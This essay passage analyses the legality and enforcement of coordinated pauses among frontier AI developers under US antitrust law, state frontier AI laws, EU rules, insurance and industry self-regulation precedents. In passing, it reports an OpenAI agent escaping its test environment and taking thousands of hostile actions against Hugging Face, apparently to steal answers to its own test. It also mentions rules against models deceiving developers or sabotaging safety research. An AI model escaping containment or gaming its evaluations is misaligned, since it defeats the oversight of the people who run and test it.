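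A joint pause could count as a limit on output because, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out, it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Courts don't always treat such limits as automatically illegal. In NCAA v. Board of Regents, a case about college football on television, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because sports teams can't offer a product at all unless they agree on some rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA.

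The Justice Department can prosecute companies or sue them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can also sue. A sympathetic federal government therefore can't protect companies from every lawsuit. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

### A pause triggered by a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most developed proposal for a joint pause in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In their scheme, a model "fails" an evaluation by showing a dangerous ability. Felstead sets out the five steps:

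1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

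Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and the legal risk depends on what obliges the companies to pause.

| Version | What makes a company pause | Exposure under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None, because the company is obeying the law |
| Voluntary pauses | Its own decision, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
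| Shared auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that tests every company's models | Considerable, but the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | Highest, with a serious risk that a court finds it illegal per se |

Even separate contracts with one auditor link the companies' output, because if one company's model fails, the others have to stop work on similar models. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the case for applying the rule of reason. The companies could probably reduce the legal risk further if a failed test bound only the company whose model had failed. But leading companies have more reason to accept a pause by everyone, because it would preserve their lead, and that version looks most like a cartel.

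Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also help to prove that an agreement exists. Companies need a firm commitment, notice of one another's results, a way to verify compliance and penalties for cheating, and a plaintiff could use each of these as evidence.

Whether the agreement is lawful matters most if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each will keep a promise to stop only if breaking it would hurt it. In an assurance game, where each company wants to stop if the others do, they might manage without a contract. Each could publish its own rule for stopping, watch the test results and expect its rivals to follow theirs. That would be much safer legally, but it wouldn't work in a prisoner's dilemma.

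A company's own promise can turn into an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead argues that merely ceasing to compete would probably be unilateral, but the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and the two could then have an agreement to restrict output. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if others verifiably did so could raise the same problem if a rival accepted it.

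### Whether safety is a defence

In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

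Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and widespread, and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. A court might therefore view a pause more favorably if it were triggered by a test and monitored by an outsider.

The engineers could have made part of this argument too, since a collapsing bridge can kill people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the danger and the narrowness of the restriction better distinguish the two cases. The engineers banned price bidding on every project, whereas a threshold would affect only models with a stated ability, and only until they had safeguards. But neither difference overcomes the Court's objection that Congress, not judges, decides when competition is too dangerous.

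An agreement is more likely to be lawful if the companies can show that it helps competition. Shared tests, for example, let customers compare the safety of different products, which gives developers a reason to compete on safety. This is a good defence of shared tests but a weaker one of a joint halt, which would leave customers with fewer new products to compare.

Antitrust experts disagree about how far existing law can take safety into account. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) asked its panel whether a deal to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Several panelists thought existing principles could handle legitimate cooperation. One objected that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The same expert feared that other social and economic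 goals would soon become excuses for anticompetitive deals.

### What rivals can do together more safely

Much of the cooperation a shared threshold needs is easier to defend legally than a shared rule for stopping. Felstead thinks companies are unlikely to face serious legal trouble for testing one another's models, exchanging reports of safety incidents or building models together for safety research. The danger is that they also exchange commercially sensitive information, such as prices or release dates. A competitor might infer some of this just from access to an unreleased model.

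*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust law could be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 but not their unreleased ones. Having an outside evaluator test unreleased models would reduce the legal risk, although even a statement that a model had crossed the threshold might hint that a release was near.

Common standards are also fairly easy to defend. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts thought a standard-setting organisation might be enough to deal with safety concerns, but another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The companies that hold the Accord's standards meetings could, for instance, choose a test that smaller developers couldn't afford. Publishing the reasons for each requirement and letting smaller developers take part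 would make this kind of exclusion harder.

A common floor could include both standards and limits on output. Instructions for running a cyber range with a fixed number of attempts and a fixed budget are a test method. A requirement to vet the customers of any model that completes the range is closer to a product standard, though it restricts sales. A ban on training more capable models until everyone is ready limits output. Companies could write the test together and let each developer decide how to respond to the results. But if they decided their responses at the same meeting, a court might still conclude that they had made an agreement.

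### The September lawsuit

Paying customers sued on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini want to represent paying users nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed, largely through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition. They say the slower development makes their subscriptions less valuable.

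The claim that the companies made an agreement looks weak because the public statements named no speed, test or date. Courts have also held that companies don't break section 1 merely by anticipating one another's moves and acting alike. A signed contract with a threshold and penalties would give future plaintiffs the evidence that this case seems to lack.

Suppose ten million subscribers who each pay $20 a month sue over a three-month pause, and a court finds that it deprived them of a tenth of what they paid for. Their loss would be $60 million, and the companies would owe triple that, or $180 million. The largest companies could afford this, though business customers might claim much more. The greater risk to safety is that a court could order the companies to abandon the agreement while the danger remained.

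Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, writing that the government need not take part in companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start giving the public confidence in safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

Both could be right about different steps. OpenAI can bring in embedded evaluators, delay its own model or publish its own threshold without anyone's permission. The exemption matters when companies discuss how fast they will all develop AI, or promise one another to stop. Altman's statement is a good answer to companies that use antitrust law as an excuse for inaction, but it doesn't show that a joint stopping rule would be lawful.

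### The position in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development. Unlike the Sherman Act, it contains an explicit exception. To qualify, companies must show that their agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it.

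In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to let washing-machine makers agree to stop making their least efficient machines, partly because of the environmental benefit to society. AI companies could cite that decision in defence of a threshold. They would find the benefit harder to prove, because anyone can measure a machine's electricity use, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is disputed.

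The EU also has a regulation that favours some joint research, on the grounds that companies with complementary skills can make more progress together. It helps companies that want to develop tests jointly but does little for those that want to halt research. As Felstead notes, the AI Act's safety duties raise standards at all the companies they cover without those companies having to agree on anything.

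### Ways to reduce the legal risk

The quickest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. Until December 2024, the agencies had joint guidelines with "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to harm competition. One covered partners with no more than 20 per cent of a market between them, and another covered joint research if at least three comparable independent efforts existed outside the collaboration. Restoring these zones would probably not help the leading AI companies, because too few comparable developers would remain outside the group.

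On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). They later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to create explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Guidance would be most useful for a safety threshold if it explained when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason.

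The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be open to new ones. He is much less open to exemptions. In September he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Companies could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would respond. This would suit a shared threshold because the companies could submit the exact test, the evaluator's powers and the conditions for resuming work. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and some of them recommended these letters. However, neither guidance nor a favourable letter prevents private lawsuits, and a later administration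 could take a different view.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers firmer protection because it binds the courts. It requires them to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, and to standards organisations while they develop standards. It also lets these groups limit damages to the actual loss, which would reduce the companies' bill in the example above from $180 million to $60 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or provide their products, so it probably wouldn't cover a joint decision to withhold a model.

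Felstead wants Congress to amend the Act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review. These pauses would then not be illegal per se, but the companies could still lose under the rule of reason if the court refused to count safety as a benefit. The amendment would therefore also need to require courts to consider safety.

Congress could instead exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law altogether. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies that share information about cyber threats or help one another counter them. A draft from the Law Reform Institute would do the same for information and assistance concerning the risks of frontier models. It would protect a company that warned its rivals about a dangerous test result, but it may not cover a promise to stop, which is not obviously information or assistance.

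Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a similarly narrow bill on threat information in July 2026, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage earlier that year.

AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since a broad exemption could also protect deals that have little to do with safety. A narrower exemption could apply only to a named test, with an outside evaluator and an expiry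 date.

A law requiring every developer to stop at a stated threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. It could also include the penalties that are so risky in a private contract. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Companies could still develop the test together and ask lawmakers to adopt it. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the subscribers who sued in September say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

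## What could enforce a threshold without a treaty

Even a lawful agreement needs someone who can enforce it. In the model of two companies that cross the same threshold, a penalty works only if its size and the chance of detection together outweigh the gain from continuing. Employees, rivals, customers, investors, insurers and a company's own government could penalize a company that breaks the agreement.

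### Employees and public embarrassment

Employees learn about unreleased models and internal test results before outsiders do. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

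Amodei called for pacing four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have hastened his call, but the Hugging Face break-in and the coming elections were also adding pressure for it. Neither Coxon nor Robinson is known to have accused a company of ignoring a particular threshold, so the companies could answer in general terms. With a shared threshold, an employee could say that a model had passed a specific test on a given date and that the company was still selling it without safeguards. An evaluator could check that claim within days.

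California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), prohibits a developer from punishing a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that the developer has broken the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

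But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and a post on X isn't one of the protected ways to report. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who was eligible and removed protection for contractors altogether. The staff who run a company's dangerous-capability tests probably do qualify, and they are the most likely to know that a model has crossed a threshold.

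### Contracts between rivals

If rival companies signed a contract, one could sue another for breaking it instead of waiting for a regulator or a public outcry. In the contract, they would name the evaluator who decides whether a threshold has been crossed and specify what each company must do if it has. A court could then order a company to keep its promise or pay damages for breaking it.

A payment large enough to deter a breach would be hard to enforce. US courts generally enforce a fixed sum for breach only if it was a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, not a punishment. Suppose a company earns $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, and its rival can show $200 million in lost profits. The company could pay the rival in full and still keep $1.8 billion. Most of the people endangered by the early release would have no claim under the contract. The company would also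 argue that the contract was an illegal restraint of trade, and a court would have to settle that question before ordering any remedy.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that developers, cloud providers and government agencies file if-then plans with a public authority, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They would back the plans with bonds or insurance, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when a trigger was met. The authority could also reward good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts.

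Mengesha designed the registry for crises that prevention has failed to stop, but it would also suit a capability threshold. It might make companies more willing to cooperate. In the climate experiments that Mengesha cites, players contributed much less to preventing a disaster when they didn't know where its threshold lay, even though they wanted to prevent it. Each company could at least use a registry to see what the others have promised to do and when, although it can't locate the point at which AI becomes dangerous. A bond held under a statute would also be more legally secure than a private penalty.

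No contract of this kind between frontier developers is publicly known.

### Claims made to customers

Consumer-protection law lets a state act against a company that misleads its customers. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, in what appears to be the first case of its kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and contrasts it with allegations that ChatGPT has encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters. The state wants civil penalties, changes to how OpenAI collects children's data, and a ruling that Altman is personally liable.

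The lawsuit concerns what ChatGPT has told its users, not whether a model crossed a threshold. A state suing over a broken threshold promise would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. That may be hard to show, because few subscribers read a safety framework before paying $20 a month.

Companies could make such a case much easier by advertising that they follow a common standard. The Federal Trade Commission has already brought dozens of cases this way over privacy. Under two successive arrangements with the European Union, American companies could choose whether to join a set of data-protection rules, but if they falsely claimed to follow them, the commission could treat the claim as deception. AI companies that displayed a mark showing that an evaluator had cleared their models would expose themselves to the same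 kind of action, which would give rivals a reason to believe the mark.

State attorneys general can also act before they sue. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to Altman on 3 August about the Hugging Face break-in. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records on the incident, earlier warnings and the safety of its evaluations. According to their letter, OpenAI did not learn that its agent had escaped until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. By then the agent had taken more than 17,000 hostile actions, apparently to steal the answers to its own test.

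The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were safe to run. Their concern is reasonable, given what had happened. But an agreement based on cyber ranges depends on tests of this kind, so a state that halted them could leave no one able to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Moving the tests to a secure outside evaluator would be better than stopping them.

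### Statements to investors

Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, and it can cover statements about safety. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission's AI cases have been much smaller. In 2024 it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

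These rules now matter more to frontier developers because Anthropic has filed to go public. When a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue over a false statement of an important fact in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research therefore carries a legal risk that a blog post doesn't. OpenAI remains private, but the general ban on fraud also covers private share sales.

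If a company hid that its best model had crossed a shared threshold, and it later emerged that the company could not sell the model for months, the share price would probably fall and investors could sue. The company would owe them for the fall in price, however dangerous the model had been to the public. It could avoid most of the legal risk by telling investors the truth and releasing the model anyway. Securities and consumer law both punish false promises more readily than dangerous conduct, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to promise less.

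### When insurers make companies safer

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when that reason is strong enough to matter. Insurance also makes companies more careless, because somebody else will pay, so it reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the added carelessness. The insurer can leave the company to pay the first part of any loss, charge more for riskier behaviour, inspect the company, or refuse cover unless the company follows certain practices.

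Insurance helps most when companies already have a reason to be too careless. One such reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a safeguard costing $600 million would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society $5 billion on average. It would save the company only $250 million, because the most the company can lose is $50 billion, so the company has no financial reason to pay for it. If the law made the company buy $200 billion of cover, priced at the average payout, the safeguard would cut its premium from $2 billion to $1 billion, saving it more than the safeguard costs.

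This works only if the insurer notices the safeguard. Trout finds that insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but have also underpriced risks to win business and settled for superficial compliance. He thinks insurance would work best for AI if the law required cover only for catastrophes and a specialised insurer covered the few leading developers. Ideally this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want them to keep their safeguards. Trout would not let a company satisfy the law with an insurer that it owns alone, since the company would still bear the risk.

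Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote an audit framework in 2025 and would gain from a larger insurance market. But much of his argument explains when insurers fail, so it doesn't depend on trusting them. The hardest problem is the size of the losses. The whole American nuclear industry has about $16 billion of cover for a single accident, far below the $200 billion in the example. An insurer bankrupted by a disaster has the same limited liability as the company it insured, and nobody has the record of past catastrophes needed to set the premium.

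A threshold would at least give an insurer something definite to inspect. The insurer could refuse to cover any model that had completed a cyber range until an evaluator approved the safeguards. For now, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires this insurance, and ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks.

### State laws that hold companies to their own thresholds

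California and New York have turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a safety framework, including how it sets its thresholds and what it does when a model may have reached one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this from California. In the European Union, companies can show that they meet the AI Act's safety duties by following a code of practice.

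| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Each company | Each company | Each company, within limits |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
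| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |

Because companies must follow their own frameworks, a shared threshold could be enforceable without any new law. If six companies each wrote the same cyber-range test into their frameworks, California's attorney general could sue any that ignored the result. SB 53 also requires each framework to describe how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices". The Accord's regular meetings could produce such practices, although the law doesn't oblige a company to adopt them.

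The weakness of SB 53 is that a company can rewrite its framework without anyone's approval. It only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of an important change. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed hacking from its policy in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change. Companies with a shared threshold would need to promise one another longer notice. Otherwise, a rival could drop the test, release its model and explain the change a month later.

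A company can also dispute what its framework means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The model had reached OpenAI's High threshold for hacking, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and rejected that reading. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't extend that exception to a failure to follow the framework. Clearer wording would reduce such disputes, as would an outside body with the power to settle what the text means.

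California's maximum fine of $1 million is about eleven minutes of sales for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, whereas a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.5 billion. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so a rival that kept its own promise could complain but not sue. A fine of this size would not outweigh the gain from releasing an important model early. Being found in breach of a safety law might do the company more harm with its customers and investors.

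SB 53 also did not cover the best-known incident since it came into force, the Hugging Face break-in. California said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of the law's $1 billion threshold. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A reporting rule could instead work like a precursor test and require a report whenever a model passes a named test or leaves its test environment.

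SB 53 was designed mainly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a scheme that lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. It calls SB 53 a first step, and says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. Rost gives American regulation of AI medical devices as an example of stronger accountability. The Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm and can take the device off the market. SB 53 gives no Californian official the power to take an AI model off the market.

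New York will be somewhat stricter. A large developer will have to file a disclosure statement before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and the companies will pay for the office that oversees them. That office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that supports mandatory transparency as a starting point.

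Congress could undo much of this. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, not yet formally introduced, that would override state laws on AI development for three years. California legislators, however, introduced SB 27 on 7 December. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research, make them wait before using new models for that research, and let the government limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports the bill but writes that a year ago he would have feared that the state would implement it badly.

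### The European code

The EU's code puts more limits on how a company writes its thresholds. As quoted by METR, it requires signatories to define "measurable" levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. A threshold like "substantially accelerates AI progress" would need a test of whether a model meets it. Signatories also promise to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Of these rules, this comes closest to a duty to stop, although the company itself makes the judgement.

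The Commission can fine companies and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the AI Act and must persuade the Commission that it meets the same duties in some other way.

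The EU is several states acting together, but the companies don't need a new treaty to use its law. They could give the Commission the shared threshold from their Californian frameworks. A breach could then cost a large company over a thousand times as much in Europe as in California.

### A release that one government stopped

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

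The withdrawal showed that a single government can take a leading company's best products off the market without a treaty or a new law. Nineteen days without those models would cost a company far more than a $1 million fine. The government can also act at once, whereas a lawsuit may take years.

The withdrawal is weaker evidence that the government would enforce a threshold, because no published test result triggered it. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Companies can't plan their safeguards around a rule they haven't seen, or know whether officials would apply it equally to their rivals. Officials could use the same power against a company they disliked, or spare one they favoured. If the department announced in advance that it would act on an independent evaluator's finding, companies would have much better reason to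 believe that everyone who crossed the threshold would have to stop.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Each operator understood that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute is called *Hostages of Each Other*.

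INPO sends a team that includes staff from other operators to grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, so a poor grade embarrasses them in front of their peers. It also increases what the operator pays to the industry's mutual insurer.

Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not act on the problems until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant in 1987. The commission had learned that operators were sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

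American plants became much more reliable after 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules in those years, so INPO's share of the improvement is unknown. INPO's inspectors and the regulator both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid.

### Chemical makers without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours that every member had to accept. For more than a decade, the programme had no compulsory outside checks and no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

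Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each factory with others of its size and type. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers already. After the programme started, members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members.

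Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't prove that membership caused the slower progress. Members may have had problems that were harder to fix, and Responsible Care also covered things that emissions don't measure, such as preparing for accidents. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later compared similar plants and estimated that members' toxic air pollution was about 16 per cent higher than non-members'. At the least, membership didn't indicate a cleaner company. Companies with poor records gain the most from a good label, and if nobody inspects them, they can have it without improving. The trade association later made independent certification compulsory.

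### Gene-synthesis firms and a shared screen

Gene-synthesis firms make DNA to order, and a customer could order part of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders to a common standard. They check each sequence against a database of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The members compete with one another and pay for the screening themselves, so rivals can evidently keep to a common, costly safety test for years without a treaty.

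A firm that screens orders loses only a few of them, though, not its best product. Screening is also easy to evade. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Some disguises were as simple as splitting the sequence or attaching harmless DNA to it. Nobody had been routinely checking whether the screens worked, and a supplier that failed faced no automatic penalty.

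When researchers led by Microsoft found that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed them, they privately told the software's makers. Several makers had improved their tools by the time the researchers published in 2025, though the improved tools still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Frontier developers could fix a faulty threshold test the same way, with a trusted group correcting it for everyone before the flaw becomes public.

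### Which conditions AI companies share

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers, to 1996 | Gene-synthesis firms | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident can hurt them all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders or peers inspect | Every plant, regularly | Not required | Occasional tests | Evaluators inside two companies |
| Cost of failing | Higher premiums, then closure | Very little | Very little | Small fines, or an unpredictable withdrawal |
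| Members compete for customers | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes | Intensely |

AI companies already have the fear of a shared disaster that brought nuclear operators together. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians proposed restrictions on the whole industry. But chemical makers had the same fear after Bhopal, and their codes were still ineffective. Nuclear operators also had inspectors inside every plant and a regulator that could shut a plant down.

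Competition will be the hardest condition for AI companies to get around. In the 1980s American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies, so they could show one another their worst problems without losing customers. If AI developers inspected one another as freely, they would give away research secrets and might break competition law. Sharing an outside evaluator would avoid most of that risk.

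That evaluator would also need a regulator to turn to when a company ignored it, as the owner of Peach Bottom ignored INPO. California's attorney general can sue a company that violates its safety framework, but the fine would be small. The Commerce Department has shown that it can take a model off the market, and the European Commission now has similar powers in the EU. The companies could ask all three to accept the same evaluator's findings as evidence. A single failed test could then lead to a lawsuit, a large fine and the loss of a company's American and European sales.

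## Developers outside the agreement, and what only states can do

Those penalties would matter little to a developer that is based and earns its money elsewhere. It could build a model with the same dangerous ability, skip the safeguards and publish the weights. An agreement among willing companies is worth keeping only if it covers enough of the field, or if the developers outside it are far enough behind.

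### Who has signed

| Developers | Seoul commitments | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Microsoft (US) | Signed | Not signed |
| Cohere, G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute (other countries) | Signed | Not signed |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu (China) | Signed | Not signed |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines (US) | Not signed | Not signed |
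| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot (China) | Not signed | Not signed |

The Accord is between the US president and American companies, so a foreign company's absence doesn't mean it refused to join. It includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest public models, but it doesn't cover every American developer. Amazon is outside it, and on 1 December published the weights of Ergo, the best American model that anyone can download. Amazon has its own safety framework and is subject to American law, so the government could bring it in fairly easily.

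Chinese developers are harder to include. Three of them signed at Seoul, but METR lists no published framework from any of the three. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba signed neither text.

### How far behind the outsiders are

Most of the strongest models from outside the Accord have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. To measure how far behind such a model is, researchers usually find the date when a leading company's public model first reached the same score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this for general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does it for the length of the tasks that models can complete. Three estimates for hacking come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight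 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Outsider's model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon) | General | 6 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Hacking | About 5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Task length | 4.4 months |
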